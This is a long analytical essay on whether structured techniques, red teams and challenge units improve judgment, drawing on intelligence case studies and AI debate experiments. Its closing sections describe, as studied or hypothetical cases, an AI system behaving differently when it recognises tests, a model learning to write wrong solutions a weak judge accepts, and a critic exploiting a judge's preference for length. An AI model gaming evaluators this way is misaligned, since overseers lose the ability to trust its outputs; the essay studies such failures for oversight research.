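Karvetski and Mandel designed their own experiment to address the complaint that earlier trials had used unrealistically exact numbers. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence consisted of background checks with verdicts such as "likely" and informants' tips graded for reliability on a scale NATO uses. The cases had no correct answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured coherence. They asked each participant what probabilities the words and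 grades implied, then checked whether that person's conclusions followed from those probabilities.

ACH brought no advantage on any of the study's measures. In both groups, the probabilities for the two hypotheses added up to more than 100%, and people changed their probabilities too little in response to the evidence. The six cases formed three pairs, and the second case in each pair was the same as the first with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped. The probabilities given by people using ACH differed between matching cases by an average of 0.22, compared with 0.18 for the others. That difference is small and just short of statistical significance. If it is real, it contradicts the common argument that structured methods at least make judgment more consistent.

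People in the ACH group also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. A tip with a 50% chance of being true favours neither hypothesis in a two-way choice, but in their matrices it had about a third of the effect of a tip that was certainly true.

ACH can reduce confirmation bias only if the bias is present. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision‐making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) taught 191 law students about either ACH or bias in general, then had them choose 6 of 24 questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Half of the questions could produce incriminating information and half could help to clear the suspect. Both groups preferred the questions that could clear the suspect, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct. The students also failed to apply ACH properly.

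*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) looked for confirmation bias in 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. The researchers gave participants completed matrices and inferred from their choices how they had used the evidence. Two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contradictory evidence. But the matrices already showed whether each item was consistent with each hypothesis, so the study could not detect people who misread evidence to suit a hypothesis they favoured, which was a large part of Heuer's concern.

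Nearly all the analysts who weighed both supporting and contradictory evidence changed their choice when the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. Only a third of those who counted just the contradictory evidence, as ACH teaches, did so, but that group had only nine people.

The same researchers ran a separate experiment with 161 students and university staff. They found that people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the matrix listed hypotheses down the side and evidence across the top, with all the evidence about one hypothesis in a single row. Heuer had chosen the opposite arrangement so that analysts would compare hypotheses one piece of evidence at a time.

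### Have the trials been fair to ACH?

Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found seven articles reporting six experiments on ACH. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgment and may harm it, although parts of it might help. They advise intelligence organisations not to make it compulsory. Mandel was an author of four of the seven articles, so the review is not an independent check on his trials. The experiments by other researchers did not show an overall benefit either.

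Supporters can reply that hardly anyone in these trials was an intelligence analyst. A reader's notes on the review, posted on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024), list the participants in each experiment. Only 69 were working or former analysts, 50 of them from the single British trial. The reader also suggests that analysts now show little confirmation bias because Heuer's book has already taught them to avoid it. If so, comparing trained with untrained analysts would underestimate his influence. The reader may be right, but that gives an agency no reason to pay for more ACH training now.

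A second reply is that the tasks were artificial, because real analysts do not receive a complete list of hypotheses or exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues answer that if ACH doesn't help on a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help on a messy one. That is convincing for the scoring rule, because vaguer evidence does not restore the base rates, but less convincing for the rest of the procedure. The four-tribe problem supplied every hypothesis and a short description of all the evidence, so participants had little need for Heuer's first two steps, listing the hypotheses and the evidence. Those are the steps he thought would have helped before the Indian nuclear tests.

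Two small studies provide evidence on whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses. According to Dhami and colleagues, the studies involved 27 junior engineers and compared ACH with two other techniques. ACH did not consistently lead to more hypotheses, but the other techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH. A better trial would give analysts an incomplete list of hypotheses and count how often they thought of the explanation that turned out to be true.

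A looser procedure might keep the useful parts of ACH. In 2021, Jennifer Stromer-Galley and colleagues published a study of a more flexible technique. Wilcox and Mandel point out that the technique had no matrix and let people use supporting evidence to rank the hypotheses. Any success would therefore be evidence for structured reasoning in general, but not for the two features that most distinguish ACH.

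The strongest remaining argument for ACH is that it leaves a written record of the analyst's reasoning, which may be all a reviewer can examine when nobody will learn the outcome. A completed matrix shows which hypotheses the analyst considered and which evidence counted against each. A reviewer can also see what is missing from the matrix, such as the population shares in the four-tribe problem.

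But a record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently from row to row. Heuer told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to add whatever was missing from it, but the nine evidently had not. A reviewer could at least notice the mismatch and ask about it, which would be harder with an ordinary essay.

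An organisation that wants a record could keep the matrix and change what goes into it. Analysts who follow a British defence handbook already ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. They then convert the answer to a score from 0 to 4 and add up the scores, which again leaves out the base rate. If they recorded the probabilities instead, along with a base rate for each hypothesis, a reviewer could check the inputs and the arithmetic. Analysts would need some training for this, but perhaps not much. Karvetski and Mandel report that in an earlier study of eight problems, only 53% of analysts always chose the hypothesis they had given the higher probability. After brief training in Bayes' rule, 83% did.

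### Correcting one bias and creating its opposite

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock warn in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that most biases have an opposite. People can be too confident or not confident enough, and they can hold on to a theory too long or abandon it too readily. A technique that pushes everyone in one direction will help those who started too far the other way and worsen the judgment of the rest.

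Analysts using ACH learn to disregard supporting evidence, which could lead them to reject a true hypothesis. According to Heuer, they also commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew, which he considered an accurate response to thin evidence. Lower confidence would help the overconfident officials in Friedman's study, but not the overcautious Canadian analysts.

The danger that ACH leads people to give too little weight to evidence for the explanation they favour is so far better supported by argument than by evidence. In the battleship experiment, a negative correlation would have shown this overcorrection. Among novices who used ACH, the correlation was closer to zero but still positive, at 0.19. Participants with ACH made no fewer mistakes, but their misreadings of neutral evidence were more balanced. They took it as support for a hypothesis about half the time (53 out of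 101), while those without ACH usually did (61 out of 78).

To find out whether ACH overcorrects, researchers would need to test it on problems where the obvious answer is right as well as problems where it is wrong. The British trial used only one problem, in which the man did not come from the largest tribe. If the obvious answer is wrong in every problem, any technique that makes people doubt it will look like an improvement.

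## What is known about red teams in real organisations?

Analysts using ACH question their own conclusions, whereas an organisation with a red team assigns other people to question them. Armies, intelligence agencies and companies have used red teams for decades, but very little of this experience shows whether red teams make judgments more accurate. Their clearest successes come from attacking working systems, which is a different activity from attacking an argument.

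### Breaking into a system and attacking an argument

A company that hires people to break into its computer network soon learns whether they can. If they reach the payroll records, the network has a weakness, even if its designers thought it was secure. The designers can fix it and ask the team to try again. A failed attempt is less informative, because a better team might have got in.

A team that reviews an analysis or a strategy can only raise objections. Someone then has to decide whether each objection is right, often the person whose judgment is under review or a manager who has relied on it. If a red team objects that a hostile state may be hiding a weapons programme, it may be twenty years before the government finds out whether the state was hiding one.

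Success at breaking into systems is weak evidence that red teams improve analysis. Hackers learn quickly which methods work, and clients can stop hiring the ones who never get in. People who criticise strategies may never learn which of their objections were sound, and their employers may not either. A hacker also needs only one way in, whereas a critic has to judge how much each mistake matters, because a real mistake in an argument may not affect its conclusion.

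War games have a winner, but umpires or a computer decide the result by applying rules. If the rules overrate a weapon, the red team may win only because of that error.

Two activities are called red teaming, so people can easily mistake evidence that one works for evidence that the other does. Someone who checks an AI company's safety report for errors is reviewing an argument, even if the company calls the work red teaming.

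### How defence organisations set up red teams

*A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017) describes exercises of both kinds run by Australian defence researchers. In one, soldiers and civilian responders practised dealing with an armed attacker on a military base. A red-team discussion then identified what had gone wrong, and the participants repeated the exercise the same day with new procedures. They got immediate feedback on the changes, although people often do better at an exercise the second time even without new procedures.

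In another exercise, participants spent two days examining how the Australian Army had produced its report on the future of land warfare. They looked for hidden assumptions, proposed better ways of writing the next report and then attacked those proposals. Nothing could be rerun to test the results, and the only check Kardos and Dexter mention is feedback from the participants.

Some of Kardos and Dexter's advice concerns rank. In a counter-terrorism exercise for Victoria and Tasmania, the red team was more senior than the people it was questioning. The organisers put it in the next room, where it could watch by video and pass questions to a facilitator, so that it would not inhibit the discussion. Kardos and Dexter also ban certain replies to a challenge, including "That will never happen".

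The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) says that every red team needs a sponsor who sets the question and is prepared to act on the answer. The ministry prefers to form a team for a particular project, with four to eight members and ideally six. Some should be experts on the subject and others good analytical thinkers who are new to it. The ministry also warns that planners may resent the team and that an unscrupulous sponsor may use it to discredit a plan.

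Earlier guidance from the British Ministry of Defence was about independent red teams. The 2021 edition mainly teaches people to question their own work, because a separate team is often too slow and expensive. Self-review lacks an advantage that the ministry itself sees in outsiders, who have no stake in the plan.

The ministry cites the Chilcot Inquiry into the Iraq war as evidence that red teaming helps. The inquiry found that the British government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty and had planned badly for the war. The ministry sees a "strong argument" that red teaming could have led to a better analysis and outcome. That is plausible, but the inquiry's findings show only that there were errors to find, not that a red team would have found them or that ministers would have listened.

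Kardos and Dexter write that the techniques are well established and have proved valid in use, citing a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. Heuer and Pherson's own standard was "face validity", meaning that a technique is designed to counter a proven error in human thinking and appears to succeed. ACH also met that standard, but in controlled trials it has generally not made people more accurate.

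Writers on red teaming agree that a team should be independent, have a clear mandate, include varied members and have the support of the organisation's leaders. A University at Albany review of recommended practices found anecdotes or expert agreement for each of these recommendations, but no empirical validation. Most of the writers who stress leaders' support cite the same 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

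The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that a review can do harm. If people practise devil's advocacy only as a formality, they may become more confident in a plan because it seems to have passed a test. An organisation that cannot observe outcomes would have trouble telling this confidence from justified confidence.

### Comparing intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies used structured techniques much more after their failures over Iraq's weapons, but they did little to find out whether the techniques helped. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 pilot study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 63 intelligence reports for signs that analysts had used such a technique.

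| Reports | Number read | Number using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency reports on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

They then judged the reports against the official tradecraft standards. The reports that used a technique covered a wider range of possible outcomes. They also separated assumptions from conclusions and set out their logic somewhat better. In the other reports, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue.

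Analysts most often used the technique of describing several alternative futures. A report that does this covers more outcomes by definition, so the main finding partly confirms that analysts followed the instructions. Analysts or their managers also chose when to use a technique, and they may have chosen it for broader questions. The reviewers could see which reports had used a technique, which may have influenced their ratings. They did not examine accuracy, and they found that the agencies' own quality reviews did not try to assess it either.

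Few of the techniques were adversarial. One CIA paper set a Team A against a Team B, and another tested the assumptions behind a widely held view. A National Intelligence Council paper assumed that an unwelcome event had occurred and explored how it might have happened, much as in a premortem. Artner and colleagues noted that readers of the Team A/Team B paper could not tell whether the analysts really disagreed or were playing roles. Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond differently to criticism depending on whether the disagreement is real or role-played.

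Artner and colleagues also proposed a better test. Researchers could choose a factual question that the agencies could not settle at the time, such as the properties of a secret weapon, and return to it once the weapon had appeared in battle. They could check whether the techniques had helped analysts reach the right answer, especially when it contradicted the conventional view. This would measure accuracy on real intelligence work, though only for questions that are eventually answered.

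### Students planning an attack

In *DESSRT*, Behlendorf and Ackerman (2023) tried to turn red teaming into a repeatable experiment. They had 143 university students play attackers in an eight-hour exercise on aviation security. They randomly assigned each student one of three attacker profiles based on historical cases, and the student designed a simulated attack. They then randomly gave each student one of three pieces of information about the CT scanners that airports use to inspect luggage, and the student could change the plan.

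The profile made no significant difference to the weapons and explosives students chose, but it affected how they tried to evade security. After reading about the scanners, 53% changed at least one part of their tactics. Only 27 students changed their target, and 18 of them said the information had influenced the change.

A client with only one red team cannot tell whether a plan reflects the attacker's situation or the habits of a few team members. With 143 people and random assignment, researchers can see which choices vary with the attacker's profile. However, the participants were students, and the experiment did not compare their choices with those of real terrorists facing the same scanners, or test whether studying the results would make an airport safer. This method is a better way to collect red-team ideas, but its value for reviewing a strategy or a forecast remains untested.

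### Team B

Two challenge units did have their work overtaken by events, which makes it possible to compare some of what they argued with what happened.

In the 1970s, critics argued that the CIA's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too reassuring. They had some grounds, because in the 1960s the agency had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outsiders examine the same evidence as the agency's analysts. Two panels studied air defence and missile accuracy. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

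Team B's members were independent, well informed and sincere in their disagreement with the CIA, which are the qualities a red team should have, judging by the experiments on dissent. However, the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agency did, and nobody convened a panel to argue that the agency's estimates were too high. The Senate intelligence committee later criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion.

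Team B concluded that the CIA had underestimated Soviet ambitions, partly by assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines other than by sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have such a system in operation. Someone who reasons this way can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment, which makes the suspicion almost impossible to disprove.

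In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own record and found that its estimates from 1974 to 1986 had substantially exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its intercontinental nuclear forces. Team B had accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet threat, so it was wrong about the direction of the error, at least on the pace of modernisation. The panel may have been correcting the mistakes of the 1960s after the CIA's analysts had already overcorrected for them.

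Pipes continued to defend the panel's work, which was mainly about what Soviet leaders wanted. He maintained that they took seriously the possibility of fighting and winning a nuclear war. Historians still disagree about this, and counting bombers cannot settle it. So even after the Soviet archives had partly opened, only some of Team B's argument could be judged right or wrong.

### The Israeli contrary-view unit

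Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, although some Israeli intelligence officers had seen the danger. Israeli military intelligence afterwards created a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

Fifty years later, the prevailing view was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The unit's head challenged this view four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which cites a Channel 12 television report. He sent papers to army and government decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and made his case at an annual strategy meeting on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence the next day.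 He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

This account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when he knew what had happened, though the two papers would be easy to check. The warning was correct about Hamas's intentions, but "a confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, Hanauer and Connell (2024), of the American Institute for Defense Analyses, write that Israeli leaders mistakenly believed that Hamas did not want a major conflict and that it could not carry out a large attack. The argument in the officer's letter addresses only the first belief. A commander who accepted it might still have prepared for rockets and left the border thinly guarded.

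Junior staff had evidence of Hamas's capabilities. A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit warned senior officers by email that Hamas had rehearsed a plan for a large attack, known as "Jericho Wall". One officer replied that it sounded imaginary. Soldiers watching the border also raised the alarm, and The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that one was threatened with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about an attack. The contrary-view unit, meanwhile, had doubts about Hamas's intentions, so the relevant information was spread across the army, much as in a hidden profile.

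Public accounts of the later inquiries focus on these other warnings and leave it unclear whether the people who received the unit's papers rejected the argument, forgot it or never read it. The army's own investigation found five warning signs from the night before the attack that officials had explained away (Ynet, *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*). Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, report newly cleared details of these signs, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards and the Hamas military chief's move to an emergency shelter.

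A team of former senior officers found many of the Israeli army's internal investigations incomplete (The Yeshiva World, *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*). The chief of staff then appointed a panel to examine why the army had not acted on the "Jericho Wall" reports, which dated to 2018. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). He disputes that he is personally to blame (Israel National News, 2026, *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*).

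Observers disagree about how widespread the mistake was. Hanauer and Connell emphasise that many working-level analysts and border observers were right, and mainly blame leaders who would not listen. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, quoted in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), thinks that most of the intelligence directorate was wrong in 2023, unlike in 1973, when its chief ignored many internal warnings. Both accounts may be right if those who saw the danger were a minority with little standing.

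The unit's existence may even have made officials too confident in their methods. Milshtein recalls that, shortly before the attack, senior defence officials marked the anniversary of the 1973 war by insisting that intelligence work had fundamentally changed. The UK Ministry of Defence warns about this kind of false reassurance, although nobody has shown that the unit caused it.

### Three ways for a review to fail

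A challenge unit can miss an error, report one that isn't there, or find a real one and be ignored. Team B did the first two. The Israeli unit found a real error about Hamas's intentions but did not persuade its readers. Its argument, as reported, did not address the error about Hamas's capabilities.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Reviewers who miss an error may need other information or colleagues. Reviewers who report false errors need someone to check their work, including someone who suspects the opposite mistake. If an organisation ignores a sound objection, its reviewers may need more authority, which is one of the conditions for effective challenge in banking.

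But giving reviewers more authority also gives more weight to their mistakes. Team B's conclusions reached the press before the end of 1976, and several of its members later served in the Reagan administration, which expanded American forces. The influence that might have helped Israel in September 2023 would have been harmful if the reviewers had been wrong. When nobody knows the outcome, an organisation cannot tell from a critic's rank or conviction whether the critic is right.

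Officials can sometimes act on a warning without believing it. Suppose they think the chance of an invasion on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and then see signs that are 100 times more likely before an invasion than on an ordinary night. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 9%. They would be right to expect a quiet night, but they should still wake the commanders and reinforce the border. This works only when the precaution takes little money or effort, whereas acting on Team B's warning meant buying expensive weapons.

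### Why case histories give no success rate

Neither the Israeli case nor Team B can show whether organisations should listen to their critics, though the first seems to suggest they should and the second that they should not. Both cases are famous for going wrong, and most of what challenge units do leaves no public record.

| What the challengers did | What the organisation did | What outsiders usually learn |
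|---|---|---|
| Found a real error | Corrected it | Little, because no disaster followed |
| Found a real error | Ignored it | A great deal, if a disaster followed |
| Reported a false error | Accepted it | Little, unless the files become public |
| Reported a false error | Rejected it | Almost nothing |

Suppose one unit issues 20 warnings and another issues 200, and ten of each unit's warnings come true. The first unit is right half the time and the second one time in twenty. If historians study only the warnings that came true, both units will seem to have been right every time. The Israeli unit had argued against the prevailing view for half a century before 2023. Without a count of its earlier warnings, nobody can say how seriously readers should have taken the papers of September 2023.

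After an attack, investigators also know what to look for. They can search thousands of documents for any that pointed towards it, and in a large organisation they will probably find some. To judge whether officials should have seen the danger, they would also need to count how often similar signs appeared and no attack followed.

Unrecorded successes bias the evidence against red teams. If a red team persuades planners to drop a bad idea, the failure never happens and the team gets no credit. As supporters point out, this makes red teams' record look worse than it is. But false alarms are hidden too, because when a red team persuades planners to drop a good idea, no one sees that it would have worked. No one knows which omission is larger.

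To calculate a success rate, an organisation would have to record every objection when the critics make it, including those it rejects, and later check which were right. That would be practical for forecasts whose outcomes are known within a few years, but most objections about rare catastrophes would stay unresolved. A correction that prevented a disaster would also look like a false alarm, because no disaster would have happened in either case.

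## Which errors can critics expose when no one knows the outcome?

Critics can help before anyone learns the outcome if they can show other people the fault they have found. They can do this for a mistake in a sum, which takes a minute to check, and for other invalid reasoning. They can also do it for misreported evidence if the people deciding can see the source. They can do much less about a disputed probability. An objection to a forecast of disaster, for example, may stay unresolved for decades.

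### Faults that a critic can demonstrate

Psychologists call an answer demonstrable if someone who has found it can prove to others that it is right. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions under which one member of a group can correct all the others in this way. The group must agree on the rules that decide what is correct, such as those of arithmetic, and have enough information to apply them. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. The member who is right needs the ability, time and motivation to explain it.

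The psychologist Peter Wason devised a much-studied example in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could.

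Only about 10% of people solve the problem alone, although *Reasoning as a social competence* points out that it takes only elementary deduction. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70–80% solved it. Later experiments found smaller but still large improvements, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another. Someone who understands why the 7 card matters can ask the others to imagine an A on its back. The others can then see the point without trusting the speaker or turning over a card.

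People don't need a common goal to learn from one another in this way. Maciejovsky and Budescu report in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* that people competing in auctions learned as much about the card problem as people working together. That is encouraging for reviews in which the author and the critic want different results. But the bidders got feedback from their payoffs, and the researchers consider this one cause of the learning. Rivals without feedback might learn less.

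Groups don't catch every logical fault, either. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso asked Argentinian students to evaluate syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In their first study, with 239 participants, groups did better than individuals overall but not significantly better on the invalid syllogisms, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

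### Four errors in a safety argument

Suppose a company argues that its new AI system is safe to release. A critic could find several kinds of error in the argument, some much easier to demonstrate than others.

An invalid step in reasoning is the easiest error to demonstrate. The company says that each of three safeguards misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and multiplies these figures to conclude that 1 in a million will get past all three. That is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If they all miss the same requests, 1 in 100 will get through. The critic can show, using only the company's figures, that the combined rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 100.

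Critics can demonstrate misreported evidence just as easily if they have the source. The company writes that outside testers found no sign that the system could help someone make a nerve agent. The testers' report says that they ran out of time halfway through. A critic can show the problem by comparing the two documents, but can't detect it from the company's summary alone.

Critics can show that an argument omits a relevant possibility. For example, a company might argue that because its AI system behaved well in tests, the system must be either well-intentioned or incapable of harm. A critic could reply that the system may have recognised the tests and behaved differently because of them. The critic can easily show that the company's argument omits this possibility and that the test results do not exclude it. Showing that it is likely enough to matter is harder, and an inventive critic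 can always think of another possibility.

A wrong probability is the hardest error to demonstrate. The company puts the chance of sabotage over the next year at 1 in 10,000, and the critic thinks it is 1 in 100. If the company had also put the chance over the next month at 1 in 1,000, the critic could prove that the company's two figures conflict, because the chance over a year cannot be lower than the chance over its first month. But if each side's figures are consistent, the two sides have no agreed rule for deciding how much each piece of evidence should count, so Laughlin and Ellis's conditions do not hold.

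Critics can prove that an analysis contains an error without knowing the right answer. After the company accepts that its safeguards may fail together, it still has to estimate how often they do. Reviewers who report only what they can prove may also fill their reports with trivial mistakes and never address the probability on which the conclusion depends. But some provable errors are serious, such as the mistaken multiplication, which could have made the system look 10,000 times safer than it was.

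People can also make mistakes when they check a claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check passes 20% of false claims when done properly, and people do 10% of checks wrongly and catch nothing in those cases. One check will catch 72% of false claims, and three independent checks will catch about 98%. But repeating a check helps only if false claims fail it more often than true ones do, and there may be no such check for a disputed probability.

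### Judges who cannot check the answer

Ministers and company directors often cannot follow an expert argument in detail, so they have to decide whom to believe. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems more capable than people by having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges between them. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have tested the proposal with questions whose answers they know but the judges do not.

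In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Without advice, the judges could do little more than guess. In some sessions, two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team, and they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, the judge heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser.

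These judges saw the right answer after every session, so they could learn which kinds of argument to distrust. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe a similar experiment in which the debaters were language models and the human judges got no feedback after their initial training. The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with neither. AI judges did worse, at 76%, 54% and 48%, but debate helped them too. The advantage of debate therefore does not seem to depend on constant feedback.

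The benefit of debate may depend on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. In the earlier experiment, 52% of judges' mistakes after hearing one adviser involved failing to get the crucial passage from an adviser who was hiding it. An opponent could quote that passage. Debate helped these judges mainly by exposing misreported and omitted evidence, which is easy to demonstrate to anyone who can trust the quotations.

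*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI judges. Debate was better than one assigned adviser on every type of task. But it was clearly better than no adviser only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. Judges who could read the text did best, so an organisation that can show its decision-makers the original evidence should do that before arranging a debate.

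Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak standard of comparison. In another analysis, they considered only cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges who heard only this adviser found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made them much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

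The adviser was usually right, so the opponent did not make judges more accurate overall, and it made them less accurate on questions about a hidden text. The same could happen in an organisation whose analysts are usually right. Adding a critic may still be worthwhile if approving something dangerous would do far more harm than delaying something safe.

The judges in these experiments had no particular reason to favour either answer, unlike most people in a dispute about risk. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and had them assess factual claims about it. Debate between two AI advisers raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61% to 60%.

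Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 with one adviser. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse with one adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs about little-known scientific and technical developments. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate, whereas with one adviser it went from 51% to 49%. Each person judged only once, so nobody could learn from feedback.

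The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its gain may have come from people who guessed badly the first time and better the second. Its final accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters had no text from which to show judges verified quotations, which may be one reason these judges did much worse than those who heard debates about stories.

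| Questions about | Accuracy without advice | With one adviser | After a debate | Feedback between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread stories, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% | Yes |
| Unread stories, AI debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% | None after training |
| Covid-19 | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | None mentioned |
| Little-known technical subjects | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | None |

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges. Majority votes after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by the judges' confidence were right 65%. Having the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help, as their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. An organisation might therefore do better to collect its reviewers' verdicts separately than to ask them to agree on one.

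### What the judge does with a criticism

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps AI judges decide if a stronger model has correctly solved programming problems and visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with each solution. Hearing the critic as well as the model's defence of its solution, rather than the defence alone, helped the judge in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

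In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if the critic gave an input on which a program would fail, the judge could work through it. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objection. One of these judges did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one.

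A critic can therefore make a judge less careful if the judge relies on the criticism instead of checking. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but their result fits Laughlin and Ellis's account, in which a demonstrable fault goes uncorrected if the audience does not follow the demonstration. One critique also worked as well as a longer exchange of replies. Extra rounds may matter more when people have to extract hidden evidence. In the experiment with human debaters, judges had ended the session after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong.

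### When argument misleads the judge

People are easiest to mislead when they hear only one side. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human advisers persuaded judges to choose the wrong answer 40% of the time. In the Covid-19 study, only 49% of the judges who began with the right answer still held it after hearing one adviser argue for the wrong one.

A lone adviser is more likely to mislead judges when the adviser is skilled. Khan and colleagues selected arguments that another model rated as more persuasive. Judges became more accurate when both debaters used such arguments, apparently because persuasive debaters were better at defending the truth than at defending a falsehood. But judges became less accurate when a lone adviser used them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes a similar finding to judges agreeing more often with stronger advisers. A red team that presents its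 objections without a reply from the planners is also a lone adviser, and if it is eloquent, it may persuade a board to reject a sound plan.

Hearing both sides can also make a judge less accurate. With no beliefs planted by the researchers, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before a debate and 79% after it, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Judges who already know most of the answers have more correct answers that a persuasive case for the wrong one could change.

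In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was about 75% instead of 73%. But a critic may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

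In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could see that the critic was winning too often. An organisation that rewards reviewers for the number of objections it accepts could create the same incentive without noticing.

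### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

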